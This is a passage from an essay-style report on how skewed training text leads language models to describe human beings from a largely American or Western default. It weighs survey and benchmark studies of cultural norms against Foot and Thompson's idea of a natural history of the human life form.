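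The second failure is more likely for any society with a decent amount of text, because training penalizes a model for averaging across societies it can distinguish. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In our example, a model that ignores who is writing and always gives "apart" a probability of 0.73 has 0.84 bits of uncertainty per statement. A model that can tell which society a statement comes from has only 0.43. This improvement is large enough that we should expect a capable model to learn something close to a separate p_c for each society, and to average across societies only to the extent that it is unsure which one a statement comes from.

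Clues in the text then shift the weights. Each society's weight becomes its share of the corpus multiplied by the probability that its members would have written the words so far, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If a story has already mentioned a courtyard shared with cousins, and such courtyards are ten times as common in the second society's writing, the weights go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.29 and 0.71, and the probability of "apart" falls from 0.73 to 0.29. If the story names the second society, that probability falls to 0.05. These shifts are a serious objection to the simple picture of a model that blends everyone into one average human.

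The objection is weaker for people who write very little. The improvement a model gets from learning a society's ways is roughly proportional to that society's share of the text. If two societies differ equally from the mixture, the improvement is about 2,000 times smaller for one with 0.01% of the corpus, about Tagalog's share of crawled pages, than for one with 20%. Still, 0.01% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which is a lot to learn from. A model is probably completely ignorant only of groups that hardly appear in writing and of matters nobody wrote down.

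There is some direct evidence that models can give more varied answers than they usually do. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions with many correct answers, where one answer can cover only about 6% of the possibilities. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, covered about 93%. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a similar method, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did, and it recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before its later training. Much of the variety that seemed lost was therefore still available. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the subject of this report because it finds that varying the language a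 model reasons in brings a wider range of cultural knowledge and values into its answers.

Tests on cultural norms are a better guide to a model's natural history of human beings than tests on jokes and lists. But the difference between not knowing about a practice and leaving it out matters for mistakes like the jelly expert's. The expert had not yet seen the second reef, whereas a model that leaves things out has, in a sense, seen it and still writes its description from the first. This should be much easier to correct, since a user only has to ask how practices vary. Unfortunately, the users who most need to ask may not think to, because they take it for granted that babies sleep in cots.

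### Who needs no label

The absence of a society's name is itself a clue, which the example has so far ignored. Writers like the novelist in Ohio leave their own society unnamed, while travel writers name the one they visit. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that statements about the first society leave it unnamed 90% of the time, and statements about the second only 20% of the time. Among sentences that name no society, the ratio of the weights is then 0.8 × 0.9 to 0.2 × 0.2, or about 95% to 5%. This raises the probability of "apart" from 0.73 to 0.86 before any rater has expressed a preference.

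Whether a group is treated as the default human therefore depends on how people write about it as well as how much they write. The best evidence for this concerns women, who are neither a small nor a distant group. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) asked whether English speakers use words like "person" more like words for men or words for women.

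They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers, here 300 per word, that a program computes from the words that tend to appear around each word. Words used in similar surroundings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 for identical use and 0 for nothing in common. The cosine for "scientist" is 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead". The embeddings came from a May 2017 Common Crawl collection of more than 630 billion words, mostly English.

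In the first study, Bailey and colleagues compared 30 words for people ("person", "somebody", "humanity") with 36 words for men and 38 for women. The average similarity was 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women, according to the *Supplementary online materials*. This looks tiny, but similarities in the study don't vary much, and the gap comes to 0.47 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The other studies replaced the words for people with words for what people are like or what they do:

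| Words compared with those for men and women | Number of words | Lean towards men (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Words for people | 30 | 0.47 |
| Common personality traits | 538 | 0.29 |
| Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.19 |
| Verbs for what people do | 252 | 0.26 |

Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "sympathetic", than to traits they considered typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both. Apparently, this corpus links men with human traits in general, but links women more with traits considered typical of women.

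Bailey and colleagues found that words for men were not significantly more frequent in the corpus than words for women, so the result doesn't seem to come from the web having more text about men. Nor did it depend on the use of "he" and "man" to mean anyone, because it held when they removed those words. It also appeared with a second kind of embedding and in a collection of biomedical research and clinical notes. Men presumably wrote a larger share of the biomedical text, yet the bias there was about the same size, which is some evidence against the idea that male authors alone produce it.

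This means the skew in the mixture formula need not be in the weights. Women are half of humanity and, going by these word counts, appear in the text about as often as men, but they still aren't the unmarked case. The default is already in p_c, in what the writers themselves leave unlabeled. A developer could give every society its fair share of the corpus and leave a bias like this untouched.

Race and gender seem to combine in a similar way. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) sorts trait words by which of four groups they are most associated with in English. White men received 59% of the traits and Black women 5%, compared with 25% per group in an even split. The study doesn't compare any of the groups with the word "person", though.

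Both studies describe the corpus better than they describe a current assistant. A traditional embedding gives each word a single list of numbers regardless of context, whereas a modern language model represents "person" according to the sentence it appears in. Such a model can follow a story about a woman without trouble. But training also rewards it for learning the pattern that Bailey and colleagues found, and when a prompt says only "a person", the model has little other information to use.

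### Sentences with no number in them

When asked about human beings, a model tends to write sentences like "babies sleep in their own beds" or "people marry for love", and rarely gives a probability. Linguists call such sentences generics. They make a general claim about a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members the claim covers, as "most" or "40%" would. Thompson's natural-historical judgments have the same grammatical form, so how models handle generics directly affects what sort of natural history they would write.

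A generic statement can hide the mixture completely. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and responds once, the user sees one unqualified sentence and can't tell that the model could have given the other. Many systems also let the operator lower a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely words even more likely. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so in our example it would choose "apart" every time, even without the raters' influence.

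Models also turn more careful sentences into generics. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can claim more than its source: replacing a claim about a limited group with a generic, putting a past result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. One of their examples of a generic is "parental warmth is protective", which doesn't specify whose parents or how many.

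Across all the models, the odds of such a broad claim were twice as high in a summary of an abstract as in the abstract itself. They were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, and the newer models mostly did worse than the older ones. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim roughly doubled. The most common change was from a claim about a limited group or number to a generic one.

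Human scientists do this too, and 54% of the original abstracts already contained a broad claim. But the models' summaries of medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing one, compared with summaries of the same articles that specialists had written for other doctors.

Careful psychology papers describe their WEIRD samples, but a summary can leave that description out. Suppose a paper reports how a few hundred American mothers put their infants to bed, and a summary says only that "mothers" do it this way. Readers of the summary can no longer tell which society the finding came from. If someone posts the summary online, a later crawl may collect it as another unmarked sentence about human beings. A fact about one form of life has then become a sentence about the human life form, even though no one invented anything.

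Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether the broader claims went beyond the source, not whether they were true. A generic can be correct, and a natural history needs generics. The newest models they tested also date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Even among the models tested, not all overgeneralized. Summaries by three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so a language model can evidently shorten a text and keep the limits its authors set.

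## What models say about people when no society is named

If training works as the arithmetic suggests, a model asked about people without a named society should describe them as resembling people in the societies that wrote most of its training text. To check this, researchers need the model's answers to prompts that name no society and a record of how people in many societies answer for themselves.

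### A sixty-sixth nation

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues treated one of OpenAI's GPT models as another country in the World Values Survey, which asks adults about topics such as religion, family, politics and trust. They used answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. Interviewers had met most of these people at home between 2017 and early 2022. The researchers asked GPT the same questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. After cleaning the data, they had 262 items left to compare.

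Across all the items, GPT came closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues then measured each nation's likeness to GPT by correlating its average answers with GPT's. Likeness fell with cultural distance from the United States, as scored by a published measure that covers 49 of the nations (r = −.70). But it also rose with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and length of life (r = .85), and with the share of people online (r = .69). The rich, connected nations and the culturally American ones are largely the same, so we can't tell from these correlations which of the three matters. GPT was also an outlier among the nations on two of the main dimensions in the data, so even the nations closest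 to it may not be very similar to it.

Most of these questions asked for GPT's own opinions, on religion for example, rather than for a description of human beings. Another task came closer to testing how GPT describes people when no society is named. Psychologists often ask people to complete the sentence "I am…" several times. People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal attributes, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention their roles and relatives. Atari and colleagues told GPT 1,100 times to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves", starting with "I am". GPT's lists described the average person by personal attributes and mentioned few relatives.

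The result is striking, but the comparison is a little uneven because the human participants described themselves, while GPT described someone else. Asking how a person may "choose" to identify might also encourage answers about personal traits.

In *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), Atari said that his team had since repeated the analysis with newer models and with the survey questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged. The interview includes no figures and doesn't name the models, so the follow-up is weak evidence so far.

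### Kissing in a public park

The fullest test so far concerns everyday manners. A natural history of human beings would surely cover when people laugh, cry, eat and quarrel in front of one another. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviors in each of 10 situations. The resulting 150 scenarios included arguing at a party, bargaining in a restaurant and kissing in a public park. Ratings ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

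Eriksson and colleagues first asked four models to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give. They asked five times for each society and scenario and averaged the answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have replaced all four.

A model can misjudge the size of cultural differences, their pattern, or both. Suppose three societies rate a scenario −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4 has the pattern exactly right but makes the differences only 40% as large as they are. If it estimates +0.4, −0.4 and 0, the differences are still 40% of their real size, but the correlation with the true ratings falls from 1 to −0.5. For each of 150 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues measured size by dividing the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard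 deviation of the survey averages, and measured pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages. They then averaged each measure over all the scenarios.

| Model | Size of differences between societies (1 = as surveyed) | Correlation with surveyed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 |

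All four models made the differences between societies less than half as large as the survey did. Small survey samples exaggerate these differences, but correcting for this raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models also captured the pattern of differences only weakly. Sampling noise would have limited even a perfect forecaster to an average correlation of about .90, but the models fell far short of that. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had already found something similar for broad cultural values, where models gave nearly all countries similar scores near the middle of the scale.

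The models' ratings differed less from one society to another than people's did. Within a typical society, though, their ratings of the 150 scenarios correlated with people's at .83 to .87, so the models could tell acceptable conduct from rude conduct. They also spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, which rules out a general habit of avoiding large numbers.

The models were much more accurate on some behaviors than on others. GPT-5's correlation averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. In all four models, accuracy was higher for behaviors that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues cautiously suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind. This would fit what we know about reporting bias. Guidebook writers may well warn visitors not to kiss in the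 street, but they are unlikely to explain where locals chat.

### The answer with no country in it

Eriksson and colleagues then had each model rate the 150 scenarios with no society named. They compared these default ratings with the model's ratings for each of the 90 named societies. They measured the distance between two sets of ratings as the average gap between them, in points on a scale that spans five points.

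| Model | Named society closest to the default | Distance to it | Distance to the model's average over all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.11 | 0.23 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the United States was the second-closest match, at 0.17. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

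The models don't treat the United States as a typical country, so that can't explain why it came first. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked each model's 90 lists by how close they were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st. The default isn't a world average either, even by the model's own estimates. A list for a single named country is typically 0.19 to 0.23 points from the model's average, and the default is at least about as far away.

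The default ratings match Americans' actual views less closely than we would expect from a plain American bias. Eriksson and colleagues also compared the defaults with what people in 90 societies had said in the survey. The United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness to the default, depending on the model.

These two results are consistent because each model's 90 lists are close together but, as a group, some way from the human ratings. On average, a model's estimates for a named society missed the survey by 0.68 to 0.93 points, which is four to eight times the distance from its default to the nearest list. The default is next to the list labeled "United States", but that label is a poor guide to which real society is nearest to the default.

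The default has some relation to real Americans, since a society picked at random would rank about 45th. The United States may also rank lower than it should, because the models rated the scenarios as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, and the distances seem to include this general severity. A strict society could therefore have ranked closer to the default just by being strict.

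### Richer countries, other languages and students

If the skew in the corpus causes these errors, models should do better on rich countries, whose people write more. Eriksson and colleagues found that, after they removed each society's overall leniency or severity, errors were smaller in societies with a higher Human Development Index (r = −.52 to −.77 across 85 societies). Most of this advantage disappeared when they allowed for two other features of the richer societies, and in two of the models no reliable link with development remained. The richer societies had more typical norms, which a model will match well if it gives every society much the same ratings. Their ratings also varied more from scenario to scenario, which was associated with smaller errors too. These results don't rule out the skew as a cause, because development and the variation in ratings are too closely correlated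 for the analysis to separate them cleanly.

Eriksson and colleagues measured how fully each model captured a society's differences from the average of all the societies, with 1 meaning fully. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and from 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. On this measure, the models captured the distinctive features of Western manners no better than those of Asian manners, which is another reason to doubt that they simply know the West better.

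Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether English prompts had hidden knowledge that the models could express in other languages. They repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in a language used in each society's survey. The average correlation with the surveyed pattern rose by .04 to .12, and the average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The differences between societies in the models' answers grew, closing 22% to 69% of the shortfall, but remained too small in every model.

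Larger differences are an improvement only if they are accurate. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. In two models, the extra differences matched the survey better than the English answers had, but in the other two they did not. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a cleaner test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the real differences between them, in English or in Arabic. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, a study of personal advice, Jeripity Venkata (2026) also found that the effect of language varied by model. Writing in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

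The survey is open to challenge because about 70% of the respondents in the average society were students, and the average age was 28. Students' average ratings correlated at .98 with those of the full samples, but this is weak reassurance because students made up most of those samples. A better check was to ask GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its estimates then correlated with the students' real ratings at .30, compared with .28 for its general estimates. So the poor match between the models' estimates and the survey's pattern doesn't seem to come from asking about one population and surveying another. The samples also agreed fairly well with nationally representative surveys on values such as belief in God (r = .85). Older Americans might still be closer to the models' default than these young ones were.

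None of this explains why the models shrink the differences. Eriksson and colleagues say their tests cannot distinguish between missing knowledge, prompts that fail to bring it out, and poor use of the numerical scale. *The Culture Within* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that knowledge often goes unused. When three models had correctly identified a country's norm in a restricted format, their free answers followed it only 65%, 69% and 81% of the time.

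### When the format changes the answer

All this evidence comes from asking models survey questions, and using a survey means assuming that whoever answers it has fairly steady views. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time. They took 180 opinion questions with answers from 15 countries and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. With ratings rescaled to a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

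In one experiment, Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked the model to compare 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it produced a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a given country did not solve the problem. Even when software had tuned the prompts on real answers, the models' answers differed from people's nearly twice as much as different countries' answers differed from each other.

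The objection most weakens the finding in *Which Humans?* that GPT's answers resemble American opinion. Sampling 1,000 answers to a question averages out chance, but if all 1,000 use the same format, any effect of that format remains. Atari and colleagues found a similar resemblance in quite different tasks, including one in which GPT, like people in the Netherlands and Finland, tended to group words by category. Format is unlikely to have pushed all of these results in the same direction, but GPT's exact placement beside the United States and Uruguay deserves little confidence.

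The findings of Eriksson and colleagues on named societies hold up better. The researchers asked the models to estimate what other people had said, which can be right or wrong, rather than what the models preferred. They also repeated 30 scenarios with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100. In every combination of model and wording, the estimated differences were between 0.39 and 0.55 times the size of the surveyed ones. Before testing three of the four models, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that models would shrink the differences. Khan and colleagues, who don't regard such evaluations as "fundamentally invalid", recommend this kind of registration.

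The result that matters most here was checked less thoroughly, because the comparison with no society named was exploratory and the alternative wordings covered only named societies. However, it compares answers from the same model on the same scale, so a quirk of format that moved all of them equally would cancel out. Four models from three companies also gave nearly the same result. I don't expect the American label to disappear under a new wording, as GPT-4o's ranking did, but someone should test it.

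### Emergency numbers, meters and metaphors

Factual questions avoid much of the trouble with opinion questions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency phone number or legal drinking age is, and asked them in 12 languages without naming a country. Across 32 models and the 11 languages other than English, 50% of responses included the US answer. The expected figure would have been 26% if the models had favored no country, since many countries share an answer with the United States.

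In 17.5% of responses, a model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the American constitution. The bias was much smaller for questions about leisure and culture, probably the category closest to ordinary life, where American answers exceeded the expected share by only 7 percentage points.

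Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The trained versions gave American answers more often. They also listed more answers per question, so this was not the narrowing that preference training can cause. The additional answer tended to be American. A response can therefore look more diverse and still treat one country as the standard.

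Other defaults are not American. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) showed models pictures of things such as thermometers and rooms and asked for a measurement, with no clue about the user. When asked where the user came from, the models mostly declined to guess, and when they did guess, they most often named the United States. Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which few Americans use in daily life. They nearly always gave prices in dollars, however.

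Miao and colleagues also asked about vaguer words, such as whether a given time counts as "afternoon" or "evening". They looked for the country whose mention changed a model's answers least, since that country should be closest to the model's default. In the three models they compared, that country was never the United States, though the margins of error were wide. A model can apparently assume its user is American and still not use words or units as an American would.

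Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, found that a single Gemini model's default varied by topic. They asked the model for metaphors about five subjects, either for one of five countries or with no culture named, and measured how similar the metaphors were in meaning. For death, the metaphors with no culture named were closer to the American ones than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones. For success, they were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones. For family, there was no significant difference in any direction.

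The result for death may partly reflect how the model treats the other countries. Of its 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 used the same image of a breaking clay pot whose air rejoins the sky. With so many Indian metaphors using that image, almost any ordinary metaphor will be closer to the American set. There was no difference for family, which is a reason not to assume that the American default extends to every part of human life, although 20 metaphors per country is a small sample.

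### Americans, or a description of Americans

People who call a model's view of human beings American might mean that the model reflects American norms, so its answers about people match what Americans really think. Or they might mean that the model describes people in general using its picture of Americans, whether or not that picture is accurate.

The factual questions can't be used to distinguish between these claims, because a model's picture of the United States is accurate on facts such as Americans dialing 911. The questions about manners are more useful because the models' picture of the United States differs from Americans' survey answers. The default ratings matched the models' own ratings for the United States in three cases out of four, and nearly did in the fourth, but they were not distinctively close to Americans' answers.

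The best evidence that models hold American views is still the 2023 values survey that compared GPT with real respondents. But that survey measured an old model's own opinions, and this kind of evidence is the most sensitive to changes in format. For everyday norms, the data moderately support the claim that models use a picture of Americans to describe people in general. That support comes mainly from one exploratory comparison, and Claude Opus 4.6's picture was slightly closer to Australia. An AI that wrote its natural history this way would be describing all people from an inaccurate picture of one society.

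## Why a description that is not a statistic can still inherit the skew

A follower of Foot could accept every measurement so far and still not be worried. Models may well base their descriptions of "people" on their picture of one or two rich countries. But a natural history does not report how common anything is, so it is hard to see how unequal amounts of text could distort one.

### One family of bobcats

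Thompson's 1995 essay *The Representation of Life* illustrates this objection with a nature documentary. The camera follows one bobcat family with three cubs, while the narrator says that the female gives birth to two to four. If the cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can shoot the summer scenes with another family without deceiving anyone, because the film is about the bobcat in general. An archive with a thousand hours of one family and ten minutes of all the others could support the same narration.

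On this view, the invented example of sleeping infants compared the wrong things. Neither the corpus figure of 73% for sleeping apart nor the population-weighted figure of 18% is a natural-historical judgment, and a model that moved from the first to the second would be no closer to one. The objection is right about this, which is a reason to doubt that matching each society's share of the text to its share of humanity would be enough to fix the problem.

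But the film-maker can swap families only because bobcat families spend the summer in much the same way. If northern bobcats left their cubs with an aunt, the swap would change the film. A few specimens are enough to describe a trait that varies little, such as the number of hearts a human being has, but human beings vary far more in who looks after the children.

Thompson accepts that many of the features in a natural history must belong to many members of the species, and says that denying this would be a bold form of Platonism. Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, two defenders of Foot, write that grasping a life form "requires actual fieldwork". *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon* (Woodcock, 2018) quotes them as conceding that observation matters. The evidence for a natural history therefore comes from specimens.

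### Finding, sorting and explaining the specimens

An inquirer has to come across specimens, decide which of them are sound, and work out what their traits are for. A skewed sample can mislead the inquirer at each step.

The fewer specimens a description needs, the more their source matters. Suppose a naturalist reads five statements about where infants sleep, drawn at random from the invented corpus. The chance that all five have infants sleeping apart is 0.73⁵, or about one in five. If the naturalist reads only sentences that name no society, where the share was 0.86, the chance is nearly one in two. If the statements came from the two societies in proportion to their populations, the chance would be less than one in 5,000. A naturalist who finds that all five agree has little reason to read more. A language model is trained on far more than five statements, including some that describe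 the other practice, but when it describes "people" it may still draw on the few examples that are most readily available.

Soundness is harder to observe than it seems, because we use the natural history itself to tell the undisturbed case from the disturbed one. Thompson points out that bobcat cubs wither if their mother leaves them alone and grow if she nurses them. Nobody thinks of her nursing as outside interference, because we already know that bobcats, unlike caterpillars, do not set out alone and start eating. The same difficulty arises with a human infant who wakes at night and feeds beside its mother. An inquirer who starts from infants in cots may see broken sleep, while one who starts from a society where infants sleep beside their mothers may think that something has gone wrong for the infant crying alone in a cot.

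Woodcock has a similar example about emus. An emu with unusually small wings looks defective until we think of emus as flightless, and then its small wings look like a sensible way to save resources. He concludes that people partly write the norms they claim to find in nature. Foot's defenders need not go so far, since observation can make an inquirer revise the description, but this leaves open what counts as a reason to revise it.

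In Thompson's own story, the jellyfish expert changed her mind only after finding so many similar jellies. How often a trait turns up is therefore evidence about whether it is damage, even though the finished judgment mentions no number. In a skewed corpus this evidence can mislead, because a practice that most of humanity follows may look rare and in need of explanation. And since natural-historical judgments allow any number of exceptions, an inquirer who began with the wrong specimens can treat each new one as defective without ever contradicting herself.

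The inquirer's own values affect her description when she says what a trait is for. Moosavi argues in *Natural Goodness without Natural History* that causes alone cannot settle that. Geologists speak of the life cycle of a volcano, and each phase depends on earlier ones, but a volcano that never completes the cycle is not defective, because erupting is not good for a volcano. To say that a creature has one trait in order to have another, we must already take some things to be good in its life. Foot thought that for plants and animals these were just development, self-maintenance and reproduction, but the list for humans is longer and much more open to dispute.

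A model might explain that infants sleep apart in order to become self-reliant, if the texts it learned from mostly treat self-reliance as an aim of childhood. A model trained on other texts might explain that infants sleep beside their mothers in order to feed easily and grow close to their kin. Either explanation also describes how infants sleep. In Thompson's logic, "P in order that Q" implies both P and Q, so anyone who accepts the first explanation must also accept that human infants sleep apart. The evidence that models slant their explanations in this way is only indirect, however, because the surveys of values and manners tested what models say people think or find acceptable, not what models say a practice is for.

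### Two households that both make sense

A false statement in a natural history may fit well with the others, so checking whether the statements explain one another may not expose it. Suppose a model writes that human beings live in small households, that their infants sleep in separate rooms, that the young move out when they are grown, and that the old live on their savings. These statements fit together, since sleeping alone prepares infants to live apart from their parents, and the old need savings because their children have left. But the model could write just as coherently that human beings live with their kin, that infants sleep beside their mothers, that children grow up among cousins, and that grown sons support the old.

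People everywhere have to make their housing, work and childcare compatible, so the practices of one society usually explain one another. A check for coherence might catch a single custom taken from another society, but it would not reveal that the model had mistaken one society's entire way of life for the human life form.

In *Species natures*, Tim Lewens (2020) raises a more general doubt about what makes one natural-historical judgment true and a competing one false, since such judgments follow neither from statistics nor from evolutionary history. He imagines two naturalists who disagree about whether killing newborns is characteristic of chimpanzees, and suspects that each could build a consistent system around their answer. Eckert (2025) finds appeals to human nature underdetermined in the same way, and blames this for substantial disagreement about their moral implications.

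Foot's defenders can answer that the two naturalists should watch more chimpanzees. Primatologists have tested four explanations of the killings against 24 years of records from one population in Uganda. If chimpanzees killed infants for meat, for example, they should eat the bodies completely and show no preference for victims of either sex. The records gave most support to a different explanation, that males kill infants so that the mothers will be ready to mate sooner. This is good evidence against Lewens's suspicion that nothing could decide such cases. But the primatologists studied a population where infanticide was common, so their records are better evidence of what the killing achieves where it happens than of whether it is part of chimpanzee life everywhere.

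An inquirer could test explanations of human practices in the same way. If sleeping apart makes children self-reliant, children who slept beside their mothers should become less self-reliant. The test requires good evidence from both kinds of society, and an inquirer who has dismissed one of them as a local exception will see no need to run it.

Thompson also distinguishes practices that depend on people's judgments from facts that don't, but using this distinction to separate local practices from the human life form would remove the part of the natural history that Foot most needs. "First one soaks the hide in lye" can be true of tanning only if somebody has made that judgment or others belonging to the same craft, because a technique nobody has ever thought of is merely a possible technique, whereas a redwood makes glucose whether or not anyone knows it. If we removed everything that depends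 on people's own ideas of what they are doing from a description of human beings, we would lose cots and weddings, but also promising, since a promise depends on people recognizing it as one. We would lose justice as a reason for action too, since Thompson himself says that human beings' treating it as a reason is part of what makes it one for them.

### How one trait enters the whole portrait

The rule for combining natural-historical judgments makes a single mistake spread. From "S's are F" and "S's are G", Thompson allows us to infer "S's are both F and G", even if we haven't found any individual that is both. Statements about most members of a group do not combine like this. If 60% of people have one trait and 60% have another, as few as 20% may have both, so a statistician has to count how many do.

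Thompson accepts that if we apply the rule often enough, we will presumably arrive at a true description that fits no member of the species, living or dead. "I mean: nobody's perfect", he writes. This does no harm if all the separate judgments are true. But suppose an inquirer has ten true judgments about human beings and adds a false one based on a local habit, that their infants sleep apart. Eleven judgments yield 2¹¹ − 1, or 2,047, descriptions if we count each judgment alone and every possible combination. Of these, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, include the false judgment, so one local habit has made just over half of the descriptions wrong. In the combinations, it appears beside real human traits, such as walking upright and learning to speak, with nothing to mark the difference.

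The rule for combining natural-historical judgments is valid, and the error comes from the premise. Claims about all human beings combine in the same way and would spread the error too, but a single infant who sleeps beside its mother refutes the claim that all infants sleep apart from their mothers. Natural-historical judgments survive such exceptions, even better than claims about "most" human beings do. A parochial premise therefore spreads error to many conclusions and is unusually hard to dislodge.

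The rule also allows an inquirer to combine traits from different societies into a life that few people, if any, lead. A model's description of marriage might combine people choosing their own spouses, from some of its texts, with wives moving in with their husbands' parents, from others. Each custom may be real in some society, yet very few couples may follow both. Because such a description need not reflect any majority, a reader cannot always recognize the skew by asking which country it resembles.

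### Hunger without a telescope

So far, the inquirer has learned about human beings by observing them. Thompson denies that human beings know their own kind only through observation. If he is right, a biased sample need not mislead them about everything.

Thompson's argument begins with what people know about themselves. In his lecture, a man gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs. He knows what he is doing before there is much for anyone to observe. People likewise know that they are hungry or in pain without watching themselves for symptoms. Thompson then argues that hunger, unlike a scar, cannot be peculiar to one person. A creature can be hungry only if hunger has a place in the life of its kind, much as a child who has never learned any method of calculation cannot be doing long division, whatever marks the child makes on paper. People can therefore learn something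 general about the human life form by reflecting on their own hunger, while a Martian could learn the same fact only by observing humans.

Hunger and thought are very different from justice, and Thompson claims only to have made room for the idea that moral knowledge might also be knowledge of the human life form from within. In the appendix to *The Representation of Life*, he goes further and says that the place of justice in human life must be "given to us from inside", and that studying human beings closely is not the proper way to discover it. If so, statistics about who writes on the web seem irrelevant, at least for a human inquirer.

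The argument is most convincing for the facts least likely to vary. I may learn from reflecting on my own hunger that human beings get hungry, but not whether they eat alone or from a common dish. Thompson acknowledges this difficulty. He says that each person's practical judgments result from upbringing and reflection, and he leaves open the "very difficult problem" of how people come to know moral truths by learning the practices of a particular society.

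He also asks whom a philosopher speaks for when she gives verdicts on the trolley problem, Foot's puzzle about whether to turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one. She might be working out what follows from the practices of the modern West, or addressing every rational being, including Martians. A naturalist will say that such verdicts can hold at most for human beings. But the philosopher can't tell from finding a verdict obvious whether it comes from being human or from growing up in Oxford. Knowing human life from within gives human beings a start that a Martian lacks, but it doesn't protect them from parochialism.

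### Martian or linguist

There is a good case for treating an AI as a Martian. Thompson compares the concept "human" with the word "I". Just as "I" refers to whoever is thinking, "human", when human beings use it, refers to the life form at work in their thinking. A Martian using the same kind of concept would refer to Martians. A language model is not human, so it cannot learn what human hunger is by reflecting on itself. It has to rely entirely on outside evidence, so the worries about specimens apply to it in full.

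Yet a Martian at a telescope sees bodies moving about, whereas a language model learns from diaries, prayers, quarrels and letters of apology. If human beings know from within that betrayal is wrong, many of them have written it down, so an AI might learn from testimony what it cannot learn by reflection. Thompson likens the naturalist to a linguist, who puts into words what her informants know simply by being able to speak. She need not be a native speaker herself, since a linguist from Peru can write an excellent grammar of Finnish.

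The comparison with the linguist seems closer to the truth about language models, but it makes the choice of sample matter again. A linguist whose informants are all Finns will write a grammar of Finnish, and would be foolish to call it a grammar of human language. People who write about right and wrong from within human life also write from within a particular society, and usually neither they nor their readers can tell which of their convictions come from being human and which from that society. An AI has an advantage over any single human being because it can compare testimony from people with very different upbringings. Their agreement is some evidence of a truth about the human life form, provided they did not copy one another. A model loses this advantage if it answers questions about "people" from its picture of one society.

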